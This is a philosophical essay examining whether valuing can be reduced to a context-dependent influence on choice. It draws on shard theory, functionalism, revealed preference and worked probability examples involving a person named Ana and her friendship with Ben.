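# Whether valuing something can be reduced to an influence on choice

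## What it would mean to reduce valuing to a mechanism

Valuing is the attitude a person has towards what matters to them, such as a friendship, a craft or a stretch of coast. It differs from the value of the thing itself, since people sometimes value worthless things and overlook precious ones. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this attitude is. Some take it to be a kind of desire, others a belief that the thing is good, and others a mixture of judgement, motive and emotion. In 2022 Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who work on AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend), offered a more mechanical answer. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, describes human values as influences on decision-making that past rewards have formed and particular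 contexts activate. The general thesis behind this, the influence view, is that valuing something is having a context-dependent influence on one's decisions that favours it. Whether this succeeds in reducing valuing to something simpler depends partly on what a reduction has to achieve.

Take Ana, who values her friendship with Ben. At least four things are true of her. She tends to choose time with him. On a free Saturday she rings Ben before anyone else, and she once turned down a better job because it meant moving away. Her mood depends on how he is doing, so she is low for a week when he loses his job and cheers up when he finds another. She feels concern for him, in the sense that there is something it is like for her to lie awake wondering how he is. She also judges that the friendship is worth having, and she could be wrong about that, for instance if Ben has been using her for years.

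Ana's emotional responsiveness to Ben's fortunes is distinct from the concern she feels, though the two are easily confused. Her responsiveness is a standing tendency, which she has even in dreamless sleep and which a friend could notice from outside, while her felt concern is an episode in her conscious life. Jahn and Beck (2023), in *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, sort the tendencies typical of valuing into behavioural, emotional and deliberative ones. Someone who values a romantic partnership is willing to compromise a career for it, is emotionally vulnerable to the partner's ups and downs, and gives the partner's needs special weight when deciding what to do. These are dispositions, meaning that the person will (or probably will) respond in a certain way if a certain condition holds, whether or not the response also has a conscious feel.

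A person can also judge something to be good without valuing it. Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, describes a music lover who judges death metal to be good, perhaps after a college class on music history, and has even been to several concerts. In the end she decides that it is not for her and that the headaches are not worth it. So the four facts about Ana usually occur together in people, but nothing so far shows that they must, or which of them make up her valuing and which merely accompany it.

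### Functional roles

The influence view characterises valuing by what it does, and many theories in the philosophy of mind characterise mental states the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* introduces these theories by contrasting mousetraps with diamonds. A mousetrap can be a sprung metal bar on a piece of wood, a sheet of glue or a box with a door, because anything that can catch or kill mice qualifies. A diamond has to be carbon with a particular crystal structure, so cubic zirconia would not be diamond even if it were just as hard and clear. Functionalism holds that mental states are like mousetraps in this respect. A state counts as a pain or a belief because of its functional role, which is what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states.

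Pain is the stock example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version, in which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans, some type of nerve activity presumably plays this role. Something quite different might play it in an octopus or a Martian, which would then also be in pain.

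The proviso about stronger desires separates functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in certain ways. A belief or desire leads to particular behaviour only in combination with others. Gene may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home, because he enjoys singing in the rain. Likewise, when Ana has flu, she stays away from Ben because she values their friendship and believes she is infectious. An observer who counted only the hours they spend together would misjudge how much she values the friendship.

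There is an obvious worry about circularity here, since the account of pain mentions belief, desire and anxiety, which are themselves mental states in need of an account. David Lewis, adapting a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed in 1972 how to get round it. One writes down the whole theory, replaces every mental term with a variable, and states that there are things standing in the relations described:

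∃x ∃y ∃z ∃w (bodily injury tends to cause x, and x tends to produce y, z and w, and x tends to produce wincing or moaning)

The sentence no longer contains any mental words. It defines pain as whatever occupies the place of x, and at the same time defines the belief, the desire and the anxiety as whatever occupies the other places.

One could write a sentence of this kind for Ana's valuing. A generous version would include her choices, her grief when Ben suffers, her attention to news of him and her readiness to defend the friendship as worthwhile. The influence view is a much thinner functional account, because it defines valuing only by its effect on decisions. A philosopher could therefore be a functionalist about every mental state and still reject the influence view because it picks out too small a part of the role valuing plays.

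Functionalists also disagree about what the word "pain" refers to. Some say it refers to the property of having a state that plays the role of pain, which a human and a Martian could share. Others say it refers to the state that plays the role, so human pain is a certain kind of nerve activity and Martian pain is something else. On the first view, Ana's valuing is her having some state that plays the right role. On the second, it is the particular mechanism in her brain that plays that role.

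### What a system does, how it does it, and what runs it

"Mechanism" is a loose word, largely because one can describe the same system at several levels. The best-known scheme of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who explained it in his book *Vision* (1982) using a supermarket cash register. At the most abstract level, a description covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles should not affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. Marr points out that these conditions together define addition.

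Below that is the level of the algorithm. The register needs a way to represent numbers and a procedure for combining them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The lowest level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also describes a tic-tac-toe machine that two engineers built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, and that ran the standard algorithm that cannot lose.

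Different algorithms can also perform the same task. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, give the example of sorting a list. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, while merge sort splits the list and combines sorted parts, but both produce the same result. They use the example to show that the claim that consciousness depends on computation is ambiguous. It could mean that the right inputs and outputs are enough, or that the right internal procedure is necessary.

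The ambiguity carries over to valuing. "Ana values the friendship" could mean that her responses follow a certain overall pattern, whatever produces it, or that a state inside her produces that pattern. On the first reading, which Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, to value a thing is to have enough of the characteristic dispositions, to a sufficient degree. On the second, the layer-account, it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable, and the dispositions are effects of that state and evidence for it. The influence view does not fit either account neatly. An influence on decisions causes the pattern, as the mental state does on the layer-account, but the definition does not require the influence to represent anything as valuable.

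*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur Marr's line between algorithm and implementation. Ana's brain is a network of neurons, so it too may have no clear boundary between the procedure and the tissue that runs it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, splits Marr's physical level into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, its functions as an organism, and its coupling with its environment. Anyone who suspects that only a living body can care about anything would look at these three levels, which a description of Ana's decision procedure would leave out.

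### Reduction, correlation, elimination and stipulation

To reduce one thing to another is to show that it is nothing over and above the other, as heat in a gas is nothing over and above the motion of its molecules. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who popularized the phrase "over and above", argued in *Sensations and brain processes* (1959) that sensations are processes in the brain, not merely correlated with them. Correlation holds between two different things, such as footprints and burglars, so a thing cannot be correlated with itself. Lightning, for example, is an electrical discharge rather than a separate thing that accompanies one.

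Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity in Ana's brain whenever she put Ben first, and never otherwise. They would have a correlation, but they would still need a reason to assert an identity. Smart thought no experiment could supply such a reason in the case of sensations, because a theory on which brain processes merely accompany or produce sensations fits the observations equally well. He favored identity because it is simpler. The rival theory needs many extra laws connecting brains with experiences, and he found such laws incredible. His argument will persuade only those who think there is no other reason to believe that experiences are distinct from brain processes.

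Something that has been reduced normally still exists. If thoughts are brain states and brain states are real, thoughts are real too. Raphael van Riel and Robert Van Gulick contrast reduction with elimination, in which a new theory replaces the old items, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*. Chemists, for example, dropped phlogiston when they explained burning by oxygen, and doctors dropped demons when they explained mental illness without them. An eliminativist about valuing would say that Ana does not value the friendship, because nobody values anything and there are only influences on behaviour. A reductionist would say that she does value it and try to explain what her valuing is.

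Some philosophers doubt that standards and reasons can be reduced without being eliminated. They argue that any reduction of the normative (what one ought to do or has reason to do) leaves the normative out, and so eliminates it, whatever the reductionist intended. Fleming (2015), in *The Normativity Objection to Normative Reduction*, replies that this objection begs the question against the reductionist if it is only an intuition. The dispute bears far more on Ana's judgement that her friendship with Ben is worth having than on her habit of ringing him on Saturdays.

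A reduction also has to do more than stipulate what a word means. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, whose model of reduction shaped the later debate, listed three kinds of link that might connect the vocabulary of one theory with that of another: a connection of meaning, a convention, and an empirical fact. An engineer may announce, as a convention, that "value" will stand for any internal factor that shifts a system's choices. The usage may be handy, but we learn nothing from it about the attitude Ana already had. Critics of scientific versions of functionalism make a similar objection when a theory departs too far from ordinary ideas about the mind. They say the theory is no longer about the same mental states.

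The two remaining links, of meaning and of fact, make for very different theories. If the link is one of meaning, anyone who fully understands "Ana values the friendship" could in principle work out by reflection that it is a statement about influences on her choices. If the link is one of fact, it has to be discovered, as it was with water and H2O. People talked competently about water for thousands of years without knowing any chemistry, and no amount of reflection on the word would have told them what water is made of. Smart makes the same point with Aristotle, who could report his own aches perfectly well even though he thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body.

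What counts as evidence depends on whether the influence view is a claim about meaning or about what valuing has turned out to be. If it is about meaning, one coherent story about a person who values something without the influence would refute it. Such stories carry less weight against a claim about what valuing has turned out to be. As Smart observes, we can imagine that lightning is not an electrical discharge, even though it is one. But the discovery claim can still be challenged without new empirical evidence. Joseph Levine and David Chalmers have argued that a reduction must explain every aspect of its target, and that leaving any aspect out leaves a gap, however good the correlations are. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker, among others, reject that demand, and some defenders of identity add that if two descriptions pick out one state, there is no further fact about why "they" go together.

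A discovery also needs an agreed starting point. Chemists could find out what water was because people could already point to it in rivers and wells. For valuing, the starting point is a set of clear cases like Ana's, and an account that fitted none of the four facts about her would not be an account of valuing.

### Three questions

Valuing reduces to an influence on choice only if valuing always involves such an influence, the influence is enough for valuing, and a full description of the influence leaves nothing about valuing out. If valuing always involves the influence but the influence is not enough, then it is only one part of valuing, and the reduction omits the rest.

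A counterexample to the claim that valuing always involves an influence on choice would be someone who values a thing that has no influence on their decisions. Because the influence depends on context, it would have to be absent in situations where it should appear, not just during an afternoon Ana spends at the dentist. Jahn and Beck describe Barak, once a devoted partner to Abby, who has become severely depressed. He no longer works at resolving tensions, hardly responds to her joys and troubles, and lacks the energy to give her needs any special weight, yet he sincerely says that he values the partnership. On the surface-account, he has stopped valuing it. A supporter of the layer-account can take his word as evidence that the underlying state is still there.

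Someone who reduces valuing to an influence on choice can reply that Barak still has his old dispositions but that depression masks them, much as packing material keeps a fragile glass from breaking. This reply is reasonable if the dispositions would affect his choices again if he recovered. It becomes less reasonable the more freely defenders use it, because if they can always posit a hidden influence, nothing could refute their thesis.

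Cases of the opposite kind challenge the claim that an influence on choice is enough for valuing. In these cases, something steers a person's choices towards a thing they do not value. In Zhang's example, Peta eats an ice cream sandwich chiefly to win a bet with her friends. She thinks ice cream sandwiches are good, and for the moment she wants one, but without the bet she would rarely if ever go out and buy one. Zhang doubts that Peta values ice cream sandwiches in the full sense. A defender of the influence view could answer that the influence in Peta favours winning, and favours ice cream only as a means. The defender would then have to explain, without relying on the notion of valuing, what makes an influence favour one thing rather than another.

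Even if both claims survived, so that everyone who values a thing has the influence and vice versa, valuing might still be something more than the influence. Campero and colleagues note that if consciousness is more than computational organisation, the right organisation might still bring it about as a matter of natural law. Consciousness and the organisation would then always occur together in practice but remain distinct, like Smart's correlated items. The telling case against a complete reduction would therefore be a truth about Ana's valuing that a full description of the influence leaves open. Two candidates are whether she is right about Ben and how her concern feels. Thought experiments about beings who behave as she does but lack experience are meant to test the second.

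Defenders of the influence view can find a precedent in a widely held theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, action-based theorists hold that if Nora desires tea, that is because she is disposed to get herself some. On this view, her good feelings about tea, her favourable thoughts about it and her frequent attention to it are effects associated with the desire, not part of it. One could treat Ana's emotions, felt concern and judgement the same way, as things that usually accompany an influence on her choices. An opponent would then have to show that at least one of them is part of the valuing and that it is not itself just an influence on choice.

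## Values as context-dependent influences on decisions

Economists once tried to describe choice without assuming even an influence behind it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference, the idea that a person's choices are all the evidence of preference that economics needs. He wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left them better off, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. Earlier economists had explained choices by utility, usually understood as pleasure or satisfaction, which nobody could observe. Samuelson complained in his 1938 note that even much of the most modern analysis "shows vestigial traces of the utility concept". He started instead from what people buy. If Ana takes the tea when she could have had the coffee at the same price, she has revealed a preference for tea. The theory then requires only that she be consistent,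 and not take the coffee next time the same tea is on offer.

According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, classical models take preference as basic and give it a content of its own, such as a liking for whatever brings more pleasure, and choice follows from it. Revealed preference theory reverses this order, taking choice as basic and treating a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing choices. On that reading, "Ana chose tea because she prefers it" explains nothing, since her preference is just her pattern of choosing.

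Amartya Sen attacked the approach in "Rational Fools" (1977). His argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment, a distinction that Peter and Schmid (2005) put at the centre of the debate in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*. Sen wrote that you show sympathy if hearing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and commitment if it leaves you feeling no worse off but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Ana might spend an evening at Ben's hospital bed because she hopes he will lend her money, because his loneliness distresses her, or because she promised to go and would rather be at home. A record of her choices would be the same in all three cases.

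Sen thought it absurd to expect a single ordering to express a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions would be "close to being a social moron" (quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). John Harsanyi had proposed giving each person two orderings, one personal and one ethical, but that gives no guidance when they conflict. Sen suggested ranking the orderings themselves.

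The influence view does better than revealed preference here, because an influence is a cause inside the agent. It can therefore distinguish three hospital visits that look the same from outside but have different causes. But Sen's objection still applies in part. All three causes push Ana towards the hospital, and someone who identifies valuing with an influence on choice has to say which of them amounts to valuing Ben.

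### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner's 2022 essay is mostly about where such influences come from. It rests on three assumptions about the brain, the first being that it learns most of its circuits from scratch. Genes lay down the general plan, but the fine wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random. Pope qualified this in a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI alignment research. He said that genes do give the cortical regions some structure at birth, but that this structure carries little information about behaviour, apart from things like a steady heartbeat, flinching from pain and a tendency to look at faces. The essay makes this assumption because a concept such as death, or Ben, forms somewhere in a person's learned picture of the world, at a location that could not have been predicted. It is therefore hard to see how genes could wire a fear directly to it.

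The second assumption is that the brain does self-supervised learning, meaning it learns by predicting its incoming signals and correcting the errors. For example, it predicts what the eyes will register in the next second and whether the body is about to fall ill. Together, these predictions build up a world model, an internal representation of what is where and what leads to what.

The brain does reinforcement learning. Simple reward circuits, which genes specify, respond to things like sugar on the tongue, and a reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. Signs that regularly precede a reward can become rewarding themselves. A dog trainer who always makes the same sound before giving a treat can eventually reward the dog with the sound alone.

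Credit assignment is the process that determines which computations get strengthened. David Udell describes a simple version in *Shard Theory*. A newborn moves more or less at random and eventually gets a lollipop onto his tongue. The sugar triggers the reward circuit, and a crude built-in rule might then credit whatever computations have just become active. Such a rule will sometimes credit the wrong computation, such as one that produced a glance at the cat. But over many lollipops, the computations that regularly come before sugar should gain more strength than the ones that produce such glances.

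Pope and Turner describe a baby who happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sip from it. The sugar triggers a reward, which makes her more likely to pick up juice in similar situations. She has no world model yet, so she can learn only shallow rules, roughly "if there is a pouch in the middle of my visual field, move my arm towards it", and cannot use the fact that there is juice behind her.

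Once the baby has a rudimentary world model, she can learn to seek juice that is out of sight. Suppose she represents the juice as being behind her and happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, grabs it as she has already learned to do, and drinks. The reward strengthens the turning as well as the grabbing. After many such episodes, she turns round because of where she thinks the juice is, even when she can't see it. Crude planning develops in the same way, because predicting which movement will bring a pouch into view also tends to lead to sugar. Pope and Turner group these learned computations together as the baby's "juice shard" because they share a history of reward.

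The baby will acquire other shards too, such as one that draws her towards friendly adults. If she kept turning from the adult to the juice and back again, she would get neither, so something has to settle on a single plan. Pope and Turner describe this metaphorically as bidding. When the juice shard is active, it raises the probability of plans that end in drinking juice, as it has in the past, and it may lower the probability of others. They compare most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium, and do not think of shards as little agents with their own world models. They do not specify how bids combine or how much weight each gets. The general idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In *The Hungry Brain*, Stephan Guyenet describes how regions of a lamprey's brain compete to produce behaviours such as fleeing or mating, while another structure, the striatum, lets the strongest through.

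Pope and Turner argue that the baby wants juice itself, not just as a means to reward. The circuits that reward strengthened in her are sensitive to where juice is, how to reach it, and what drinking it involves. Nothing in that history requires them to represent reward. If she could set off her reward circuit without any juice, her juice shard would have no tendency to bid for doing so, since it has never bid for anything of the kind. This explains how a learning process that looks selfish could produce a person who cares about something other than her own gratification. Whether heavily trained AI systems come to pursue reward itself is a further question, on which critics of shard theory have doubts.

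Friendship is supposed to form in the same way. In CHAI's example, a person's reward circuitry responds when a friend smiles, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet up or telling a joke. Ana's habit of ringing Ben on Saturdays would have begun with many episodes like these. By now it works through her idea of Ben, so she can plan a birthday surprise for him three months ahead.

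One experiment, which Pope brought up on AXRP, does not fit this account neatly. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that mimics extreme salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, although their experiences with it had all been unpleasant. Following the researcher Steve Byrnes, Pope explained that genes set up a predictor for the taste of salt, and experience links this predictor to whatever is associated with salt in the world model. An inborn routine for salt shortage can then make that object attractive. The host, Daniel Filan, said this sounds different from reward simply strengthening behaviour. Pope did not think it very different, since the brain can select behaviour by a specific measure, here saltiness, as well as by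 reward in general.

Whoever is right about that, the deprived rats have a context-dependent influence on their choices that favours the sprayer, even though they were never rewarded for approaching it. This influence does not strictly meet the definition of a shard. Someone could therefore reject Pope and Turner's account of how values form and still think that valuing is an influence on choice.

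### The definition and its breadth

In an appendix on terminology, Pope and Turner defend their definition of values as contextual influences on decision-making, and add a claim about what such an influence feels like. They call the definition "type-correct", a term from programming, where a value's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a number, a list or a function. They mean that an influence on decisions is the right kind of thing for a human value to be, and that a utility function, which some theorists look for, is the wrong kind.

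A utility function assigns a score to every possible outcome, whether or not anyone is facing a choice about it. The agent needs a separate procedure to search for the outcome with the highest score. A shard, by contrast, influences the process of deciding itself, in some situations and not others, and it may not evaluate outcomes unlike any the agent has encountered. For example, Ana's friendship with Ben makes her think of ringing him when she has good news, but it need not include a score for every way the friendship could go over the next forty years.

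The contrast is less sharp in Pope's later remarks. He told AXRP that people have values in two ways. One is a bias in which plans occur to them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that would also get her out. The other is an ability to compare plans or outcomes and rank them. The bias fits the idea of an influence very well, but ranking outcomes is at least similar to grading them. Pope could say that people make these comparisons a few at a time and in a particular context, which falls well short of giving everything a fixed score. Even so, bidding would then be only part of how values affect decisions.

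The definition also lets people value things they would rather not value, as when someone has a donut shard and wishes it were gone. For Pope and Turner, a person reflectively endorses a value when her other shards, the ones that bear on what sort of person she will be, bid for keeping it. An arachnophobe's fear of spiders influences her decisions, but those other shards bid for getting rid of it. Pope and Turner therefore think it is normal to want one's values to change, and they expect the same of any intelligent agent that learns in the way they describe. This resembles Sen's ranking of rankings, except that the higher level consists of the same sort of influences as the lower.

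However, an urge for a donut does not always come from a donut shard. A shard is united by a history of reward, so the urge alone does not show which shard produced it. A man who suddenly wants a donut may have learned to like sugar in any form, or the company at the donut shop, or he may just be hungry. To find out, one would have to see whether he still wants the donut in other circumstances, such as when ice cream is equally close or when his friends have gone home.

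Pope and Turner prefer the term "donut shard" because most people would not list donuts among their values. After Turner tested positive for COVID and realised that he would have to isolate alone, he supposed that he might have acquired an influence against taking COVID tests. If values are context-dependent influences on decisions, this influence is a value, though he would rather call it an anti-test subshard, meaning a component of a shard. He conceded that the definition is unusually broad and that this is "a real cost".

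Filan made the related point that what people think of doing also depends on what they have done before and what is easy for them, most of which seems to have little to do with values. Pope replied on AXRP that what we call values differ from these other influences mainly because we endorse them, and so do other people, who let us know which preferences they would like us to have. A programmer who is better at Python than at JavaScript might happily take a pill that reversed this, but she would not take one that stopped her being a good person.

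This is a sensible answer, but it adds something to the definition. The programmer's ease with Python influences her decisions in some contexts and favours Python, so it counts as a value under the 2022 definition, but hardly under the test Pope offered in 2023. He can reconcile the two by saying that endorsement itself consists of further influences. In that case, whether something is a value in the ordinary sense depends on how influences are arranged, and the presence of one is not enough.

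### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what it means for an influence to depend on context. Suppose Ana has a free evening and can either spend it with Ben or work. Her friendship influence bids 2.0 for Ben when he is present and 0.5 when he is absent. Work gets a bid of 1.0 in both cases. Since Pope and Turner give no rule for combining bids, take the softmax rule, which is common in machine learning and turns bids into probabilities:

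P(Ben) = e^b / (e^b + e^w)

Here b is the bid for Ben, w is the bid for work, and e is about 2.718. When Ben is present, the probability that Ana chooses him is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. When he is absent, it is 1.65 / (1.65 + 2.72), or 0.38, so she usually works. On the influence view, she still values him when he is absent, because her valuing him consists in the whole pattern of bids across situations, including the weak ones.

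Now try to get the same figures from a fixed utility for each option. Under the softmax rule only the difference between the two numbers matters, because the formula can be rewritten as

P(Ben) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b − w))

The probability of choosing an evening with Ben is 0.73 only if its utility is 1.0 higher than that of an evening's work, and 0.38 only if its utility is 0.5 lower, so no single pair of utilities can produce both probabilities. A perfect maximiser, who always takes the option with the higher utility, fits even worse, since she would choose the same thing every evening.

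A defender of utility can account for context by writing it into the options, but this method can fit any pattern of choice, so it doesn't explain the one that occurs. "An evening with Ben when he is here" and "an evening with Ben when he is away" become separate options, and utilities of 2.0 and 0.5 give the right figure for each. More generally, if Ana chooses Ben over work with probability p in some context, with p strictly between 0 and 1, then a utility of 0 for work and ln(p / (1 − p)) for Ben in that context will reproduce p. The method would work even if she chose Ben nine times out of ten on evenings when a pigeon had landed on the windowsill and one time in ten otherwise.

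The influence view has the same problem. If a bid can take any size in any context, a friendship influence with the right bids will also fit the pigeon case. Shard theory avoids this only because it also constrains how bids vary. A shard should be most active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it, and for the friendship shard those situations included Ben but not the pigeon.

Context-dependent choices are not always evidence for shards, either. When Ben is away, seeing him may mean an hour on the bus, and a fixed utility function that gives the bus journey negative value could yield both of Ana's figures without any change in what she wants. To tell the explanations apart, one would have to make Ben equally easy to reach in both cases, say by having him in the next room with the door open or shut.

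### Drowning children and the sweets aisle

Pope and Turner use this idea to explain why most people would wade into a pond to save a drowning child, as in the philosopher Peter Singer's example, yet give little to save children in distant countries. They suggest that one inborn circuit may produce reward at the sight of a smile and another may draw attention to large eyes. When adults comfort a lost child or help her find her parents, they see her smile, and credit assignment strengthens a concern for children's happiness and safety. Nearly all of these episodes happened face to face, so the resulting shard is highly active when a child is visibly in trouble, less active when one merely knows that she exists, and least active at the thought that people are suffering somewhere.

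The usual evolutionary explanation is that our ancestors lived in small groups, where those who helped their neighbours did well. Pope and Turner think their explanation from past reward makes a special adaptation for nearness unnecessary. Both explanations could be true, since evolution might have produced the reward circuits. But if past reward explains the gap between people's responses to near and distant need, the gap should be smaller in people whose warmest relationships were by letter or online. It should be about the same in them as in others if people have an inborn bias towards whoever is physically close.

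The account can also explain why some people avoid the sweets aisle of a supermarket. A shopper who wants to be healthy knows that she will probably buy sweets if she walks down it. Her health shard can therefore bid against entering the aisle while she is still at the door and her sweets shard is barely active. With invented numbers again, the sweets shard might bid 3.0 in the aisle and 0.2 at the door, while the health shard bids 1.0 in both places. By the softmax rule, she would buy sweets with probability 0.88 once in the aisle, but would enter it with probability only 0.31. Her overall chance of buying them is about 0.27, so the health shard usually prevails despite being weaker in the aisle, because it acts before she gets there.

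Over time this should strengthen the healthy influence further, because the sweets shard gets less practice and fewer rewards while shards that can plan ahead continue to be rewarded. Pope and Turner expect shards that pursue a goal across many contexts to gain control as those that merely react lose it. A utility theorist could explain the supermarket example in much the same way, with a long-term preference for health and a temptation that grows with proximity, but shard theory also proposes how both developed.

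### Objections to the theory of learning

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* finds the theory's emphasis on context plausible but its picture of learning too narrow. Conditioning, in which rewards shape behaviour, is one of several ways in which people learn. Conscious, top-down thought can interrupt an automatic action, as when someone reaches for a carton of juice and then stops because it belongs to a colleague's lunch. It can also connect experiences from different settings into one outlook. People also learn a great deal by imitation and from what others tell them. Someone might become devoted to prison reform after reading a single book, without ever having been rewarded for helping prisoners. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author granted that the theory is probably correct about very basic reinforcement learners, but wondered whether larger and more complex ones might develop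 higher-level goals that govern the rest.

Pope and Turner have an answer, since they count thoughts among the things that reward strengthens. A shard shaped by past friction with colleagues could prompt someone to remember whose lunch it is, and the book on prisons could have engaged older concerns about cruelty or fairness. This may well be true, but one could explain almost any case of self-control or sudden conversion this way. The explanation would be more convincing if we could use it to predict which books would work on which readers.

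Genetics poses a different problem for shard theory. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with their genetic differences. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled twin studies of 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. For most traits, the family home made little difference. Political and religious values are also moderately heritable. Critics have concluded that shard theory is a version of the blank slate, the view that nearly everything in the mind comes from experience.

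Pope rejects the label. He told AXRP that his first guess for any behavioural trait would be about half genetic and half environmental, which is close to what twin studies report. He thinks genes influence values mostly indirectly. A person whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up liking sweets, even though no gene specifies a desire for ice cream. He has also cited the domestication of foxes, arguing that breeders could hardly have selected for tameness if the foxes' reward circuits did not vary. Because reward circuits operate throughout life, genetic influence need not fade after infancy.

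Filan asked how circuits that respond to sugar and smiles could make twins raised apart similarly religious. Pope agreed that this was one of the more difficult cases, and suggested that inherited circuits might respond more or less strongly to a feeling such as awe, which would make religious gatherings more rewarding for some people than for others. This mechanism is still hypothetical.

Pope also argues that the genome, which has only about three billion base pairs (the units of the genetic code), is too small to specify most of the brain's contents. His critics have the stronger case against this argument as it stands. A short computer program can generate a very elaborate structure, and a growing brain can rely on regularities in its surroundings, such as gravity, that genes need not specify. The genome's limited size makes learning important, but we can't infer from it which values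 people learn.

None of this counts against the influence view itself. If genes directly wired in an attraction to faces, that attraction would still influence choices in some contexts and not others. It would fail to be a shard only because it wasn't formed by reinforcement.

Both supporters and opponents of shard theory say it is hard to test. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* describes the theory as promising but calls this difficulty a ["dreadful problem"]. No one can yet quantify the theory's concepts, so it is difficult to prove any particular explanation wrong. There is also no agreed procedure for identifying the shards in a given brain or neural network. In reply to a similar question, Turner said the best way to refute the theory is to disprove its assumptions. If the brain did not do reinforcement learning, or if evolution had equipped it with a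 large set of specialised modules, the theory would lose most of its support. He did not expect the theory to rule out many values or actions, since people with different histories value very different things.

With that reply, the theory can be tested by checking whether the brain does reinforcement learning. But many rival accounts also assume that it does, so confirming this would not favour shards over any of them. A better test would use a record of someone's past rewards to predict in which situations a given value should be strong or weak, and then check the prediction. Nobody has such a record for a human being.

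Another critic asked what shards add to a learned value function, the part of a reinforcement learning system that estimates how much reward to expect from a situation. The Go-playing program AlphaGo used a neural network for this. Neural networks are generally sensitive to context, so the concept of shards doesn't seem necessary to explain why a learned value function would respond differently in different situations. Pope's own account of the brain includes something like a learned value function, to explain how the trainer's sound becomes rewarding to the dog.

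A value function may give a single estimate that can't be divided into a part about juice and a part about friends, whereas shard theory predicts several contextual goals that can be influenced separately. Turner and his colleagues looked for such goals in a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the layout. Interfering with different channels inside the network also had different effects on where it went. Turner took this as evidence of shards, and said that he would not have tried the experiment without the theory. The result does support the idea that a trained system can have separable, situational goals, which the idea of a single value function would not have led anyone to look for.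 But a maze network is very different from Ana, and an ordinary value function could also turn out to have separable parts.

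## Influences on choice that are not values

Suppose that shard theorists are right about learning, and that Ana's brain contains many separable, situational influences on what she does. Some of them would be values in the ordinary sense, such as whatever makes her ring Ben on Saturdays. It does not follow that all of them would be. Turner was reluctant to call his aversion to COVID tests a value, and one can turn that reluctance into an argument against the influence view:

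1. If valuing a thing is nothing more than having a context-dependent influence on one's decisions that favours it, then anyone who has such an influence values the thing.
2. Some people have such an influence favouring a thing that they do not value.
3. Therefore, valuing a thing is something more than having such an influence.

Premise 1 assumes that the influence view is an identity claim, on which being a value is the same as being an influence on choice. Someone could instead hold that every value is an influence on choice but deny that every such influence is a value. CHAI's summary, which describes values as influences formed by reinforcement, is compatible with this weaker claim. Pope and Turner do not adopt it, since they defend their phrase as a definition and accept that it makes a craving for donuts a value. The argument does not apply to anyone who holds the weaker claim, but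 they then have to say which influences are values.

Premise 2 rests on judgments about particular people. People who regard the influence view as a discovery may ask us to revise some of these judgments, just as biologists rejected the old opinion that whales are fish. But they can't ask us to revise all of them, because the view has to explain clear cases like Ana's.

### Tiredness, habit and belief

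The philosopher Michael Stocker observed that tired, apathetic or despairing people may see clearly what good they could do and still lack the will to do it. Michael Smith takes up this observation in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. He treats tiredness, apathy and despair as interfering with the normal link between judging an option desirable and wanting it. These states influence choice, but it would be odd to call them values.

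The softmax rule shows why. Suppose an evening with Ben gets a bid of 2.0, an evening's work gets 1.0, and tiredness halves every bid. The probability that Ana sees Ben falls from 0.73 to 0.62, so tiredness has made her likelier to work. Now replace the work with a concert that gets a bid of 3.0. The same halving raises the probability that she sees Ben from 0.27 to 0.38. Tiredness of this kind just makes her choices more random, and helps whichever option was weaker. A defender of the influence view can exclude it by requiring an influence to favour the same thing whatever the alternative is. (Tired people also want to sleep, of course, but that is a separate influence, and it does have an object.)

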